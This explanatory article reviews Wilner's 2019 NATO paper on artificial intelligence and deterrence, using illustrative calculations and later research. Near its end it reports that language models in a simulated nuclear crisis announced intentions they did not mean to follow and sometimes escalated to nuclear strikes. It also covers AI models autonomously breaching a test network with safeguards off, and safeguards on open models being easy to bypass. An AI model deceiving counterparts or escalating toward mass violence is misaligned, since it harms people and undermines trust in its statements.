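# Alex Wilner's 2019 NATO paper on artificial intelligence and deterrence

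## What the paper is and the theory of deterrence it uses

*Artificial Intelligence and Deterrence: Science, Theory and Practice* is a 2019 conference paper by the Canadian political scientist Alex Wilner about how artificial intelligence (AI) might change the way states and armed groups deter one another. Deterrence means using threats to convince an adversary not to take an unwanted action. Strategists developed most of the theory for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and later scholars extended it to terrorism, crime and cyberattacks. Wilner's paper is an early attempt to extend it to AI, and it ends with nine short speculations about how AI might affect deterrent threats.

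### Wilner and the London symposium

Wilner teaches at the Norman Paterson School of International Affairs at Carleton University in Ottawa. Before he turned to AI, he spent years studying adversaries who seem hard to deter. In his 2015 book *Deterring Rational Fanatics*, he argued that deterrence still had value against terrorist organisations, rogue states and "cyber warriors". Many people at the time thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had discredited it. He mainly used the targeted killing of Taliban leaders in Afghanistan to show that precise strikes could change how militants behave.

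Wilner was more guarded about cyberattacks. In a 2017 article on cyber deterrence and critical infrastructure, he described a "yawning gap" between what governments expected of cyber deterrence and what they got from it. He listed seven limitations, including the difficulty of identifying attackers, commanding retaliation through computer networks, setting red lines (limits that would bring a response if crossed) and noticing when deterrence had failed.

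Wilner's background in foresight probably explains the form of the AI paper. According to his Carleton University faculty profile, *Alex S. Wilner*, he worked at Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight laboratory, and has trained more than 1,400 public servants in foresight methods since 2017. Foresight practitioners describe several possible futures so that officials can prepare for them, without forecasting which will happen. They often produce lists like the paper's nine points about what AI might do to deterrence, which are best read as possibilities rather than predictions.

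Wilner presented the paper at "Deterrence and Assurance Within an Alliance Framework" (SAS-141), a symposium that NATO's Science and Technology Organization held at King's College London on 17 and 18 January 2019. "Assurance" here means convincing allies that the alliance will protect them. *The NATO Alliance* (2019), a report by King's College London, mentions an audience of staff, students and participants from NATO and partner countries, so Wilner was speaking to practitioners as well as academics.

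Canada's Department of National Defence funded Wilner's AI Deterrence project through the Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS) programme. Carleton University dates his two IDEaS grants to 2018–2021, so the 2019 London paper came near the start of the work. The project's main findings appeared two and a half years later in *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021), which drew on dozens of interviews and consultations with specialists in North America, Europe, Israel and elsewhere. The 2019 paper has no comparable evidence and is better read as a statement of what the project might investigate.

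### How the paper proceeds

Wilner begins with a primer on AI for readers who know defence better than computing. He then describes uses of AI in surveillance, intelligence and weapons, and reviews what think tanks and governments had written about the technology. He ends with the nine points, which he calls a "speculative accounting" of AI's possible effects on deterrence.

Wilner considers how AI might improve a defender's protection against attack, strengthen the threat of retaliation, and help weaker actors against stronger ones. He also discusses the prediction of an adversary's behaviour, the effects of machine speed (decisions and actions too fast for human deliberation), and the danger that one side will feel pressure to strike first. He says little about signalling, the communication of threats, capabilities and intentions to an adversary. Some of these effects would strengthen deterrence,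 while others would weaken or redirect it, so the paper doesn't reach a single verdict on AI.

### Four waves of deterrence research

Wilner places his subject within the history of deterrence research, which scholars usually divide into waves. The first wave, just after 1945, was the earliest thinking about the atomic bomb. In the second, during the 1950s and 1960s, scholars used game theory to analyse the nuclear stand-off. In the third, from the 1970s, they checked those models against historical cases and the psychology of leaders. The fourth began after the Cold War, grew quickly after 2001, and focused on adversaries far weaker than the states they threaten, such as terrorist groups.

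Wilner cites a chapter by the American scholar Jeffrey Knopf for the waves of deterrence research. In a 2010 conference paper with the same title, *Terrorism and the Fourth Wave in Deterrence Research*, Knopf found a surprising degree of agreement that deterrence remained relevant to terrorism, though nobody expected it to work every time. He also found that the field had proposed more than it had tested, and he asked for more empirical work and more attention to the trade-offs between approaches. Wilner's speculations about AI are at an earlier stage and have the same lack of testing.

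By 2021 Wilner and colleagues were writing that a fifth wave of deterrence research was emerging, with AI as a prominent feature. They were trying to build the field they were describing, and the label matters less than whether AI requires a new theory or only new examples for the old one.

### Denial, punishment and delegitimization

The theory in the paper needs two parties. The defender issues a deterrent threat, and the challenger decides whether to act in spite of it. A textbook shorthand, which is not specific to Wilner, helps to separate the kinds of threat. The challenger acts if

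*pB* − *qC* > *S*

where *p* is the chance that the action succeeds, *B* is what the challenger would gain from success, *q* is the chance of retaliation, *C* is the harm that retaliation would do, and *S* is what the challenger expects if it holds back. All five are the challenger's own estimates. A defender with formidable weapons that the challenger has never heard of has changed nothing in the sum.

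Suppose, with invented numbers, that an armed group is thinking of attacking a port. It estimates a 0.6 chance of success, with a gain of 100, and a 0.3 chance of retaliation, with a harm of 100. It values doing nothing at 20. The attack is worth 60 − 30 = 30 to the group, which is more than doing nothing, so it attacks.

Deterrence by denial discourages an action by convincing the challenger that it will not gain what it wants. If better guards and sensors lower the group's estimate of its chance of success to 0.4, the attack is worth only 10, and holding back is the better choice. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation without changing the chance of success. If the group comes to believe that the chance of retaliation is 0.5, the attack is again worth 10. In a note to his 2017 article, Wilner observed that the US Defense Science Board had renamed deterrence by punishment "deterrence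 by cost imposition" but kept roughly the same definition.

Deterrence by delegitimization is the newest of the three and came out of research on terrorism. The defender attacks the beliefs or justifications that support the action, for instance a religious argument that permits killing civilians. In the shorthand, this lowers *B*. If the group or its supporters come to see the attack as less worthy and its value falls from 100 to 70, the sum comes to 12 and the group does not attack. Knopf counted delegitimization among the three approaches to terrorism that had received the most attention, along with denial and indirect deterrence, which targets the people and states that terrorists depend on. He found the sharpest disagreement over punishment, particularly threats against the societies that terrorists claim to represent.

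Wilner first expected AI to affect two terms in this shorthand, certainty (*q*) and severity (*C*). In Carleton University's *New Research Explores AI's Implications for Defence, National Security and Intelligence*, a news story from early 2020, he said that AI "could improve the certainty and severity of a coercive message". He added that "we don't know yet", which was fair given the evidence at the time. *New Technologies and Deterrence* (2020), a chapter he wrote with Casey Babb, a doctoral student at his school, suggests that AI may let its users gather intelligence from several sources and act on it in real time, which would make punishment more certain and more severe.

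Compellence is the use of threats to make an adversary do something it otherwise wouldn't, such as withdraw from territory it has taken. Theorists generally consider it harder than deterrence because an adversary that is deterred can pretend it never meant to act, while one that is compelled has to give in publicly. Coercion is the general term for both. The nine points mostly concern deterrence, though many of the tools Wilner describes could be used for either.

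### Five conditions for a deterrent threat

Wilner lists five prerequisites, and each can fail separately.

The challenger must be rational enough to connect its actions with their consequences, but it need not calculate well, and it may want things the defender finds abhorrent. The title of Wilner's 2015 book uses "rational" in this sense.

Both sides must also prefer to avoid violence. A group that values fighting for its own sake, or expects to gain recruits from being bombed, may see retaliation as a benefit, in which case a threat of punishment encourages the attack it was meant to prevent.

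The third condition is communication, which Wilner joins to reassurance. The defender has to tell the challenger what it must not do, what will happen if it does, and that nothing will happen if it refrains. People often forget the last part. In the port example, a group that expects an attack on its camps whatever it does has little reason to hold back. If the defender convinces it that restraint will bring safety, the value of holding back might rise from 20 to 40, above the 30 that its original plan is worth. The defender has then deterred the attack without adding guards or missiles.

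The challenger must also believe that the defender can carry out the threat (capability) and that it will (resolve). Together, capability and resolve make up credibility. AI makes capability harder to demonstrate, because software is harder to display publicly than a missile. The 2019 paper does not explore this problem in much depth.

Finally, the defender must know who its adversary is. States could usually take this for granted in the Cold War, but not in cyberspace. Two of the seven limitations in Wilner's 2017 article are failures of conditions on this list. If nobody can attribute an attack, the defender has no one to threaten, and a vague red line is a failure of communication. Readers can therefore test any claim about AI and deterrence by asking which condition AI would make easier or harder to meet. Wilner supplies the conditions and the speculations, but he leaves readers to work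 out many of the connections between them.

### What the paper promises and what it delivers

In the abstract, Wilner promises a "comprehensive conceptual map" of AI and deterrence, but in the text he more accurately calls what he offers a "laundry list of thoughts". His nine short points cannot show how the effects of AI relate to one another, as a map would have to. For example, they cannot show under what circumstances a gain in denial would outweigh a new temptation to strike first. Wilner also does not rank the points or say how likely he thinks each one is.

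Wilner is also inconsistent about how new the subject was. He writes in the abstract that no academic study of it exists, but in the introduction that very few do. The second claim is safer, and he made a similar one in 2020, when he told Carleton University that the connection between AI and deterrence had "barely been explored".

A more serious gap is that the nine points do not develop two ideas from Wilner's introduction. One is that AI may take human emotion out of decisions about war, and the other is that machines may reduce human casualties. Both are central to deterrence theory. Deterrent threats work largely through fear, and it is unclear what happens to them when software makes some of the choices that frightened people used to make. A defender that can retaliate by risking machines instead of soldiers makes a more believable threat, but a challenger with the same machines also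 has less to lose by attacking.

The paper has no separate conclusion and makes no recommendations to governments. Although a defence ministry was paying for the project, this fits the stage the work had reached. A year later, ahead of a conference at Carleton for 60 people from universities, government, the military and industry, Wilner was still describing the task to Carleton University as "building the concepts from the bottom up", and hoped policy would follow.

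### The restriction to narrow AI

Wilner limits his analysis to narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as recognising objects in images or sorting intercepted messages. He leaves general AI, which could do almost any intellectual task a person can, to science fiction. This was a sensible way to keep the subject manageable in January 2019. It also shaped his argument, because he treats narrow AI as a tool that either the defender or the challenger uses, changing one of the quantities in the challenger's calculation.

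By late 2026 the premise no longer described the leading systems, since a single general-purpose model could write software, prove theorems and find weaknesses in computer networks. The debate on deterrence had already gone beyond it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, discussed a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI might open a window for a preventive strike. She treated the idea as an example of the hype around military AI, but it raises a possibility that Wilner's scheme did not cover, that one state might threaten another to stop it from building AI.

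## Denial, punishment and help for weaker actors

Wilner's first point is that AI could improve a defender's protection and so strengthen deterrence by denial. His second is that swarms, groups of cheap drones that coordinate through software, could be used for punishment. His fifth point concerns fabricated video as a threat, and his seventh concerns how commercial AI could help the weak against the strong. In all four cases, the effect on deterrence depends on what the other side believes, which is harder to observe than how well the technology works.

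### Better defence as better denial

The reasoning behind the first point is that AI sorts through sensor data faster than people can, so the defender notices an attack sooner and stops more of it. An adversary that expects to fail then has less reason to try. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, suggested that AI could help missile defenders find incoming missiles, track them and tell real targets from false ones.

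The main difficulty, which Wilner raises himself, is that a perfect defence defeats an attacker without deterring it. If the challenger discovers the defence only when its missiles are brought down, the defence has changed the result of the attack but not the decision to launch it.

A small change to the earlier shorthand makes the difference visible. Add the cost of mounting the attack, and count holding back as worth zero. The challenger then attacks if

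*pB* − *c* − *rP* > 0

where *c* is the cost of attacking, *r* and *P* replace the earlier *q* and *C* for retaliation, and *p* and *B* are still the chance of success and the gain. Suppose that *B* is 10, *c* is 1, *r* is 0.3 and *P* is 10. These numbers are an illustration and do not come from Wilner.

| Situation | Believed *p* | Value of attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interceptors | 0.6 | 6 − 1 − 3 = 2 | Attack |
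| Interceptors the challenger knows about | 0.2 | 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 | Refrain |
| The same interceptors, against a swarm that can overwhelm them | 0.5 | 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 | Attack |
| Interceptors the challenger has not heard of | 0.6 (really 0.2) | 6 − 1 − 3 = 2 | Attack, and probably fail |

The last row shows prevention without deterrence. The interceptors work equally well in the second and fourth rows, but they deter a first attack only if the defender reveals enough about them to change the challenger's estimate. They may also deter later attacks somewhat, because the challenger learns about them when the first attack fails.

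With these numbers the challenger breaks even at a *p* of 0.4. Interceptors that lowered *p* from 0.6 to 0.45 would stop a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but they would deter none, because *p* would still be above 0.4. Better defence is nearly always worth having, but it improves deterrence only when it lowers the challenger's estimate of *p* below the break-even point. Wilner gives this condition too little attention in his first point.

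That point equals (*c* + *rP*) / *B*, so it falls as attacks become cheaper or retaliation becomes less likely. If an attack costs almost nothing and nobody will retaliate, even a small chance of success makes it worthwhile, and only a nearly perfect defence can deter it. AI may both improve the defence and lower the cost of attacking.

### Swarms as punishment, and the return "towards the middle"

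A state that wants to retaliate has to get past the other side's defences. It can do this through saturation, which means sending more cheap drones than the defences can stop. The individual drones don't have to be very good. If a base has 20 interceptors that never miss and 30 drones arrive together, 10 get through, and so would any additional drones.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explained why AI might make such tactics more attractive. Since the Second World War, modern militaries have moved towards small numbers of expensive, high-quality systems. If software can coordinate large numbers of cheap platforms at machine speed, the expensive ones become vulnerable and quantity starts to matter again. He also noted that a military swarm has to reorganise itself in real time while an enemy shoots parts of it down, a technical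 obstacle that commercial swarms may never face.

A defender could use a swarm to make retaliation more likely, more damaging or both. If the swarm raised *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 in the first row of the table, the attack would be worth 6 − 1 − 6 = −1, and the challenger would not attack even if the defender had no interceptors. The same drones would raise *p* if the challenger had them, as in the third row, so swarms are not specifically a tool of deterrence.

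Wilner expects defensive swarms to follow offensive ones. He suggests that together they will push coercion back "towards the middle", because defenders will use their own swarms to recover what attackers gain from theirs, leaving neither side much better at threatening the other. Horowitz's example of the machine gun offers some historical support. The gun was useful for attack when only one side had it, but helped create the stalemate of the trenches once both sides had it, along with barbed wire.

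The conclusion depends on more symmetry than Wilner establishes, though. If both sides acquire defensive swarms, the defender's might lower the challenger's chance of success, *p*, from 0.6 to 0.4, while the challenger's own swarm protects it from retaliation and lowers *P* from 10 to 4. The attack is then worth 4 − 1 − 1.2 = 1.8, close to the original 2, so coercion returns to roughly where it was. But if the defender retaliates with missiles that drones can't stop, *P* stays at 10 and the attack is worth nothing. If the challenger instead attacks by a route that the defender's swarm doesn't cover, *p* stays at 0.6 while *P* still falls to 4, and the attack is worth 3.8, almost twice as much as before.

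So the "middle" is one of several possible outcomes, depending on the particular weapons each side has. Eleven months after Wilner's talk, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), still treated the effect of applications such as drone swarms as one of the most important open questions.

### What air defence in Ukraine can show

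Russia's drone campaign against Ukraine is a useful test of saturation, although most of the drones fly largely pre-set routes and do not coordinate as a swarm would. Ukraine's air force reported that Russia launched 810 drones and decoys and 13 missiles on the night of 6–7 September 2025. It said it shot down or jammed 747 of the drones, about 92 per cent, and four of the missiles.

That is a very high interception rate against the drones, but it did not discourage Russia, which sent nearly 600 drones and decoys in a single night three weeks later. The shorthand may help explain why. Long-range drones are cheap compared with missiles, so *c* is low. Ukraine was also already striking back at Russia and would have continued whether or not Russia launched a particular raid. That punishment therefore does not affect the decision, and the attacker compares only *pB* with *c*. A raid may be worthwhile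 even if only eight drones in a hundred get through, particularly if the other 92 use up the defender's ammunition.

Ukraine's air defence may have deterred some attacks. Russia may have avoided well-protected targets, or kept crewed aircraft away from Ukrainian cities because of the defences there. Interception rates don't measure this, because they count only the attacks that took place. Better evidence would be raids that commanders planned but then cancelled or moved to another target because they expected to fail. A rising number of drones is also ambiguous, since an attacker may send more because the defence is stopping most of them.

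The campaign is evidence against the simplest version of Wilner's first point, that a better defence discourages attack more or less automatically. It is much weaker evidence about a state that has not yet gone to war, because that state still has to consider retaliation, and a failed first strike could do it serious harm.

### Cyber defence

Denial is harder on computer networks, because attacks are cheap and attackers are hard to identify. The best recent evidence on an attacker's chance of success is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government. It describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, without human help.

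AISI had tried to make this difficult. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the models to find. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its test networks before.

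| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The network had no active defenders. A real security team might have noticed the model during those 15 hours and removed it. AISI made a similar point in its account of an earlier model, noting that its previous test networks did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) added that a setup error had given the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions.

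The AISI test had no defenders watching the network, which limits what it can show about deterrence. Defenders lower an intruder's chance of success, and they also collect traces that might identify the intruder, which makes retaliation more likely. The test therefore measures how well a carefully built but unattended network resists attack, and the network did not resist the newest models. The test provides no evidence about whether attackers would be discouraged, since nobody in it was deciding whether an attack was worthwhile.

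The cost of each attempt matters as much as the success rate. Suppose a criminal group hopes to extort $1 million and expects no retaliation. At $168 an attempt, the attack pays for itself if it works once in about 6,000 tries. A real operation has other expenses, such as gaining a first foothold and hiding the money. But even if each attempt cost a hundred times as much, the group would need to succeed only once in about 60 tries. Denial alone is unlikely to deter an attacker with those odds, though it can still prevent most of the damage.

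According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". If the people who built a defence can misjudge it that badly, a defender has little basis for telling a challenger that an attack is bound to fail.

Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff had a range of leading models search a test copy of the institute's own research platform for faults. They found and fixed several, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The fixes improved protection, which supports the technical half of Wilner's first point. However, AISI could act quickly because it controlled the system. An organisation that runs software written by others has to wait for a fix and then install it, while an attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it. Whether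 AI helps denial on balance depends on how fast organisations repair what the models find, and the exercise was too small to measure that.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), published before these results, collects forty-four ways AI might affect cyber conflict and reaches the suitably cautious conclusion that the field is too varied for one answer about whether attackers or defenders will benefit.

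### Commercial AI and weaker actors

In his seventh point, Wilner suggests that commercially available AI may help weak actors against strong ones. His concern is that an attack costing a few hundred dollars is within reach of people who could never afford a missile.

Horowitz had explained the mechanism in more detail the year before. Technologies with only military uses, such as stealth aircraft, tend to spread slowly because rivals have to steal them or work them out from observation. Commercial technologies spread faster because companies sell them abroad and competitors copy them for profit. In the nineteenth century, railways let armies move and concentrate faster, but merchants wanted them too, so dense networks soon covered many countries and no army kept the advantage for long. AI could spread in the same way, leaving the first country to develop a capability with only a short lead.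 Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less, and software is easy to copy.

Horowitz also set out how AI could make strong actors stronger. Software that manages a whole battle has no close civilian equivalent, and even a commercial image-recognition system needs protection against jamming and deception before an army can rely on it. Strong actors will benefit if the most valuable military AI is of this kind, or if only the richest can afford the computing. Horowitz also thought that owning a technology mattered less than reorganising around it. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had found a better way to combine them.

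Evidence from 2026 favours rapid spread, at least for hacking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported an AISI analysis of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run. On cyber tasks they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. They were also much cheaper, and users could easily get round their safeguards. AISI warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the larger jumps that came after February 2026, so the gap may have widened since.

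Wilner concedes that weaker actors face limits, including access to the data needed to train a system. This was a serious constraint on the narrow AI he had in mind. For example, an armed group that wanted software to recognise a particular air-defence radar would need many images of that radar. A general-purpose model removes much of this difficulty for hacking and writing, because its developer has already trained it. The limit probably still holds for tasks that depend on military sensors.

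The effect of this on deterrence is less clear. If a weak state can threaten a strong one's power grid, it gains a form of punishment it did not have before, and the strong state may hesitate to attack it. An armed group that uses the same tools to attack is a challenger, and better tools make it harder to deter. Wilner groups both cases under help for the weak in his seventh point. Horowitz does not separate them either, since his subject is the balance of power between states.

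### Fabricated video as a threat

Wilner's fifth point, on fabricated video, is the hardest to fit into the theory. Suppose a foreign government shows a candidate for office a convincing fake video of her taking a bribe. If it threatens to publish the video if she promises new sanctions, it is practising deterrence, because it wants her not to act. If it threatens to publish the video unless she leaves the race, it is practising compellence, because it wants her to act. Both are blackmail, which means threatening to ruin someone's reputation unless she complies. If the government publishes the video without demanding anything, it is trying to sabotage her campaign rather than coerce her.

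In the theory's terms, the blackmailer is the defender and the candidate is the challenger, though these labels carry little moral weight. The blackmailer threatens punishment and can prove its capability unusually easily by sending her the file. Its reassurance is weak because it cannot show that it has destroyed every copy and could always make another fake, so the candidate has little reason to think that giving in will protect her. She can also go to the police or the press first. As voters grow used to fakes, each new one should do less harm, although doubt about all video would also help politicians who want to deny real recordings.

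All of this differs from deterrence by delegitimization, which Wilner had helped to develop. Long and Wilner (2014), in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, proposed that the United States and its allies challenge the ideological motivations behind the story al-Qaida told about itself to recruit militants and supporters. The article's subtitle quotes the phrase "Army Whose Men Love Death", which describes people whom threats of punishment do little to deter. A fake bribery video leaves the candidate's reasons for supporting sanctions unchanged and threatens her with personal consequences if she acts on them.

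A fabricated video could serve delegitimization if it targeted a group's justification for its actions. A government might, for instance, circulate a fake recording of a militant leader mocking the religious rules he imposes on his followers, hoping they would stop believing in the cause. This would be risky because followers who discovered the forgery would have new evidence that their enemies lie about them, which would strengthen the belief the government meant to weaken.

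## Prediction, machine speed and the incentive to strike first

Wilner's fourth, sixth and ninth points concern decisions more than weapons. The fourth is that AI anticipates what an adversary will do next. The sixth is that both sides fight at machine speed, which may tempt one of them to attack early. The ninth is that states that let machines decide to kill gain an advantage over states that don't. Prediction reveals openings to attack, but these are brief when both sides fight at machine speed, and a state that delegates the decision to machines might be able to act in time.

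### Anticipating an adversary's next move

Suppose a navy trains software on ten years of a rival's patrols, radio traffic and exercises. The software learns to recognise preparations for seizing an island, and the navy starts getting its ships there first. Wilner allows that the rival may then give up, having decided that the navy will be waiting whatever it tries, or may turn to brash and novel moves that the training data give no basis for predicting.

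Which of these happens depends on whether the rival has an untried attack that is likely enough to succeed. In the earlier illustration, the challenger attacked only if it put its chance of success above 0.4. Suppose prediction cuts the chance for a familiar attack from 0.6 to 0.2. The rival then holds back if its best untried attack has a 0.3 chance, but switches to that attack if the chance is 0.5. In the second case prediction hasn't deterred the rival, and the defender may be worse off because its commanders have prepared for the familiar attack and may misjudge how far the attacker means to go.

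Prediction also tends to become less reliable when a defender uses it to deter. The rival must know that it is predictable before it will be deterred, but that knowledge gives it a reason to change its habits. The old data then becomes a poorer guide to what it will do.

### The objection from abductive reasoning

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that machine learning is inductive, meaning that it generalises from past cases, while command in war requires abductive reasoning, meaning inferring the best explanation from sparse evidence. If satellites show a country's missile launchers leaving their base, the country might be holding an exercise, fearing an attack or preparing to launch one. Data on past exercises show what is usual, but a commander needs to explain this departure, which may have no precedent.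 Hunter and Bowen hold that more data or computing power cannot solve this problem.

*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an old joke that illustrates the worry. Officials feed all their data on the Vietnam War into a computer, ask when they will win, and leave for the weekend. On Monday they find a card that reads "You won in 1965."

Hunter and Bowen cite Wilner once, at page 14-11, in a "see for example" note. The note also lists two other NATO papers, one on AI in operations planning and one on AI for tactical analysis and training. The notes on either side cite the American and British defence AI strategies. Wilner therefore appears as one example of defence writing on AI, and Hunter and Bowen do not separately rebut his argument about deterrence.

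Hunter and Bowen's article, submitted in November 2022, is about narrow AI. The general-purpose models of 2026 also learn by induction, from enormous amounts of text, but much of that text is people explaining things. A system that learned by induction might still make good abductive inferences. *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), helps to make that possibility testable by dividing abduction into generating possible explanations and selecting the most plausible one.

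*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 sets of such problems. In one simple test, a model chooses the more plausible explanation connecting two observations. Without writing out its reasoning, the smallest Qwen model was right 65 per cent of the time and the largest 90 per cent. This is evidence against the claim that scale cannot help, at least on easy cases. Generating an explanation was harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 88 to 93 per cent on the selection test, but only 62 to 66 per cent when it had to write its own diagnosis of a medical case.

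In the test most relevant to deterrence, models had to identify the group behind malicious computer activity. They received evidence in four to six batches and named a culprit after each one, but they rarely revised their first answer. That would be dangerous in a crisis, where a system might decide early that an adversary was "preparing to attack" and interpret all later evidence to fit that conclusion. However, the researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning for this test, or set it to the minimum, and they did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The models that broke into AISI's test network, by contrast, did check their own hypotheses.

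*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) questions whether language models reason abductively or only appear to. To a commander, it matters more whether their explanations are right, especially in unfamiliar cases. By that standard, Hunter and Bowen's objection fails as a claim about what is possible in principle. It is still a valid practical warning, because a wartime adversary hides evidence and plants false clues, and few benchmarks include an opponent who does either.

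### The argument from speed

Wilner's sixth point depends on four premises:

1. Faster decisions with AI give one side an advantage.
2. Rivals notice and copy it.
3. Each side's AI then reacts to the other's, so insights lose value quickly.
4. Opportunities to act on them become brief.

Therefore, the argument concludes, striking first becomes more appealing.

Deciding faster is an advantage mainly when the faster decision is as good as the slower one. *New Technologies and Deterrence* describes AI shortening the time between intelligence, political decisions and coercive action, but that also means mistaken decisions are made and acted on sooner. The foreword to Pfaff (2026), *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, rejects the idea that decision advantage comes from replacing military judgment with faster computation. It gives more weight to systems that show their uncertainty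 and adapt better than the enemy's.

It is more plausible that a rival would copy efforts to speed up military decisions. According to CISS, a Pakistani think tank, a NATO targeting programme seeks to cut the time from information to military decision by more than half. A rival that learned of this would have an obvious reason to want the same reduction.

Insights lose value in roughly the same way in financial markets. When several trading firms run similar software, their trades correct a mispriced share almost at once, so each firm has less time to profit. A military insight may also lose its value quickly if the other side can detect that it has been found and move. Some insights last much longer, such as the location of an airfield, which cannot be moved.

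The final step in the argument is the weakest, because a brief opportunity favours attack only if striking first leaves a state better off than waiting. In the table's invented example, a state expects to suffer 100 units of harm if its rival strikes first and none if there is no war. The table shows how likely the rival's attack would have to be before striking first made sense.

| What the state believes its first strike would do | Harm it expects after striking first | It strikes only if it puts the chance of a rival's attack above |
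|---|---|---|
| Leave most of the rival's retaliatory force intact | 95 | 95% |
| Destroy about half of it | 60 | 60% |
| Destroy nearly all of it | 30 | 30% |

If a rival's forces would survive a first strike, a state has no more reason to attack during a five-minute opening than during a five-day one. But if the state thinks it can destroy nearly all of those forces, even a moderate fear of being attacked is enough reason to strike first. The fear can then grow on both sides, because each knows that the other may strike out of fear and so thinks an attack is more likely. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

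Acting on insights that expire quickly may also be unsafe. Suppose a country has ten mobile missile launchers, any one of which may be able to destroy a city if it survives a first strike. A rival's AI locates each launcher with 95 per cent reliability. If the errors are independent, the rival has only about a 60 per cent chance of locating all ten correctly. If a short delay lowers the reliability to 90 per cent, that chance falls to about 35 per cent.

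Another gap in the argument is that brief opportunities create pressure to act only if they are also rare. If AI constantly produces new ones, a state that misses one can wait for the next. The argument works better for computer networks, where an intruder may lose access for good when the defender repairs a flaw. However, an attack on a network rarely removes the victim's ability to retaliate.

### Fear for the launchers

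The belief in the last row of the table can be dangerous even if it is false. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in the RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that what adversaries think AI can do may matter as much as what it can really do. A state that fears its launchers can be found might disperse them, put them on higher alert or prepare to fire sooner, and its rival could mistake any of these steps for preparation to attack.

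Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that after finding an opponent's launchers, an attacker attempting a disarming strike would have to track them all at once, pass their locations to its own forces and wait for the weapons to arrive. By then the launchers would probably have moved. Finding submarines with small underwater drones presents different problems, because the drones have limited power and communicate poorly through water. Horowitz allows that faster progress in AI, batteries and communications could change this.

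His main claim is that a potential target has little reason to take risks with AI if it is confident in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If it lacks that confidence, it may accept dangerous uses of AI to gain speed. Such a state might adopt launch on warning, firing before the incoming missiles land, or pre-delegation, giving junior commanders advance authority to fire. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate. A strong state that uses AI to hunt for a weaker one's launchers could therefore lead the weaker state to automate more of its own decisions.

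Speed can also help, because if AI recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders have more time to decide whether the warning is real. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. AI might give an officer in Petrov's position more time to think, or it might lead the officer to trust a false warning. Horowitz expects excessive trust to be the greater danger early on, when enthusiasm for a technology exceeds its reliability. Later, people may trust it too little, until experience corrects their expectations.

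Horowitz concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to test these ideas. His account is still more useful than the general argument from speed, because it identifies which states should worry others and why. In his later book, *Deterrence under uncertainty*, Geist cautions that AI could have a large effect on deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain safe. Secure launchers remove one strong reason to strike first, but leaders can still misread a rival's intentions.

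### Simulated crises

RAND, an American research institute, explored some of these dangers in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Human players handled a conflict in which militaries used AI and autonomous systems. They chose how much autonomy to give their systems, partly to show resolve. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

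The game supports one part of Wilner's sixth point by showing a plausible way for machine speed to cause unwanted escalation, though a single exercise cannot show how often this would happen with real forces. It offers little support for the idea of a deliberate first strike, since the players escalated by accident, not to exploit a brief opening.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. They reasoned about each other's beliefs and sometimes announced intentions they did not mean to follow. Threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare but occurred. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, although the models sometimes reduced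 the level of violence.

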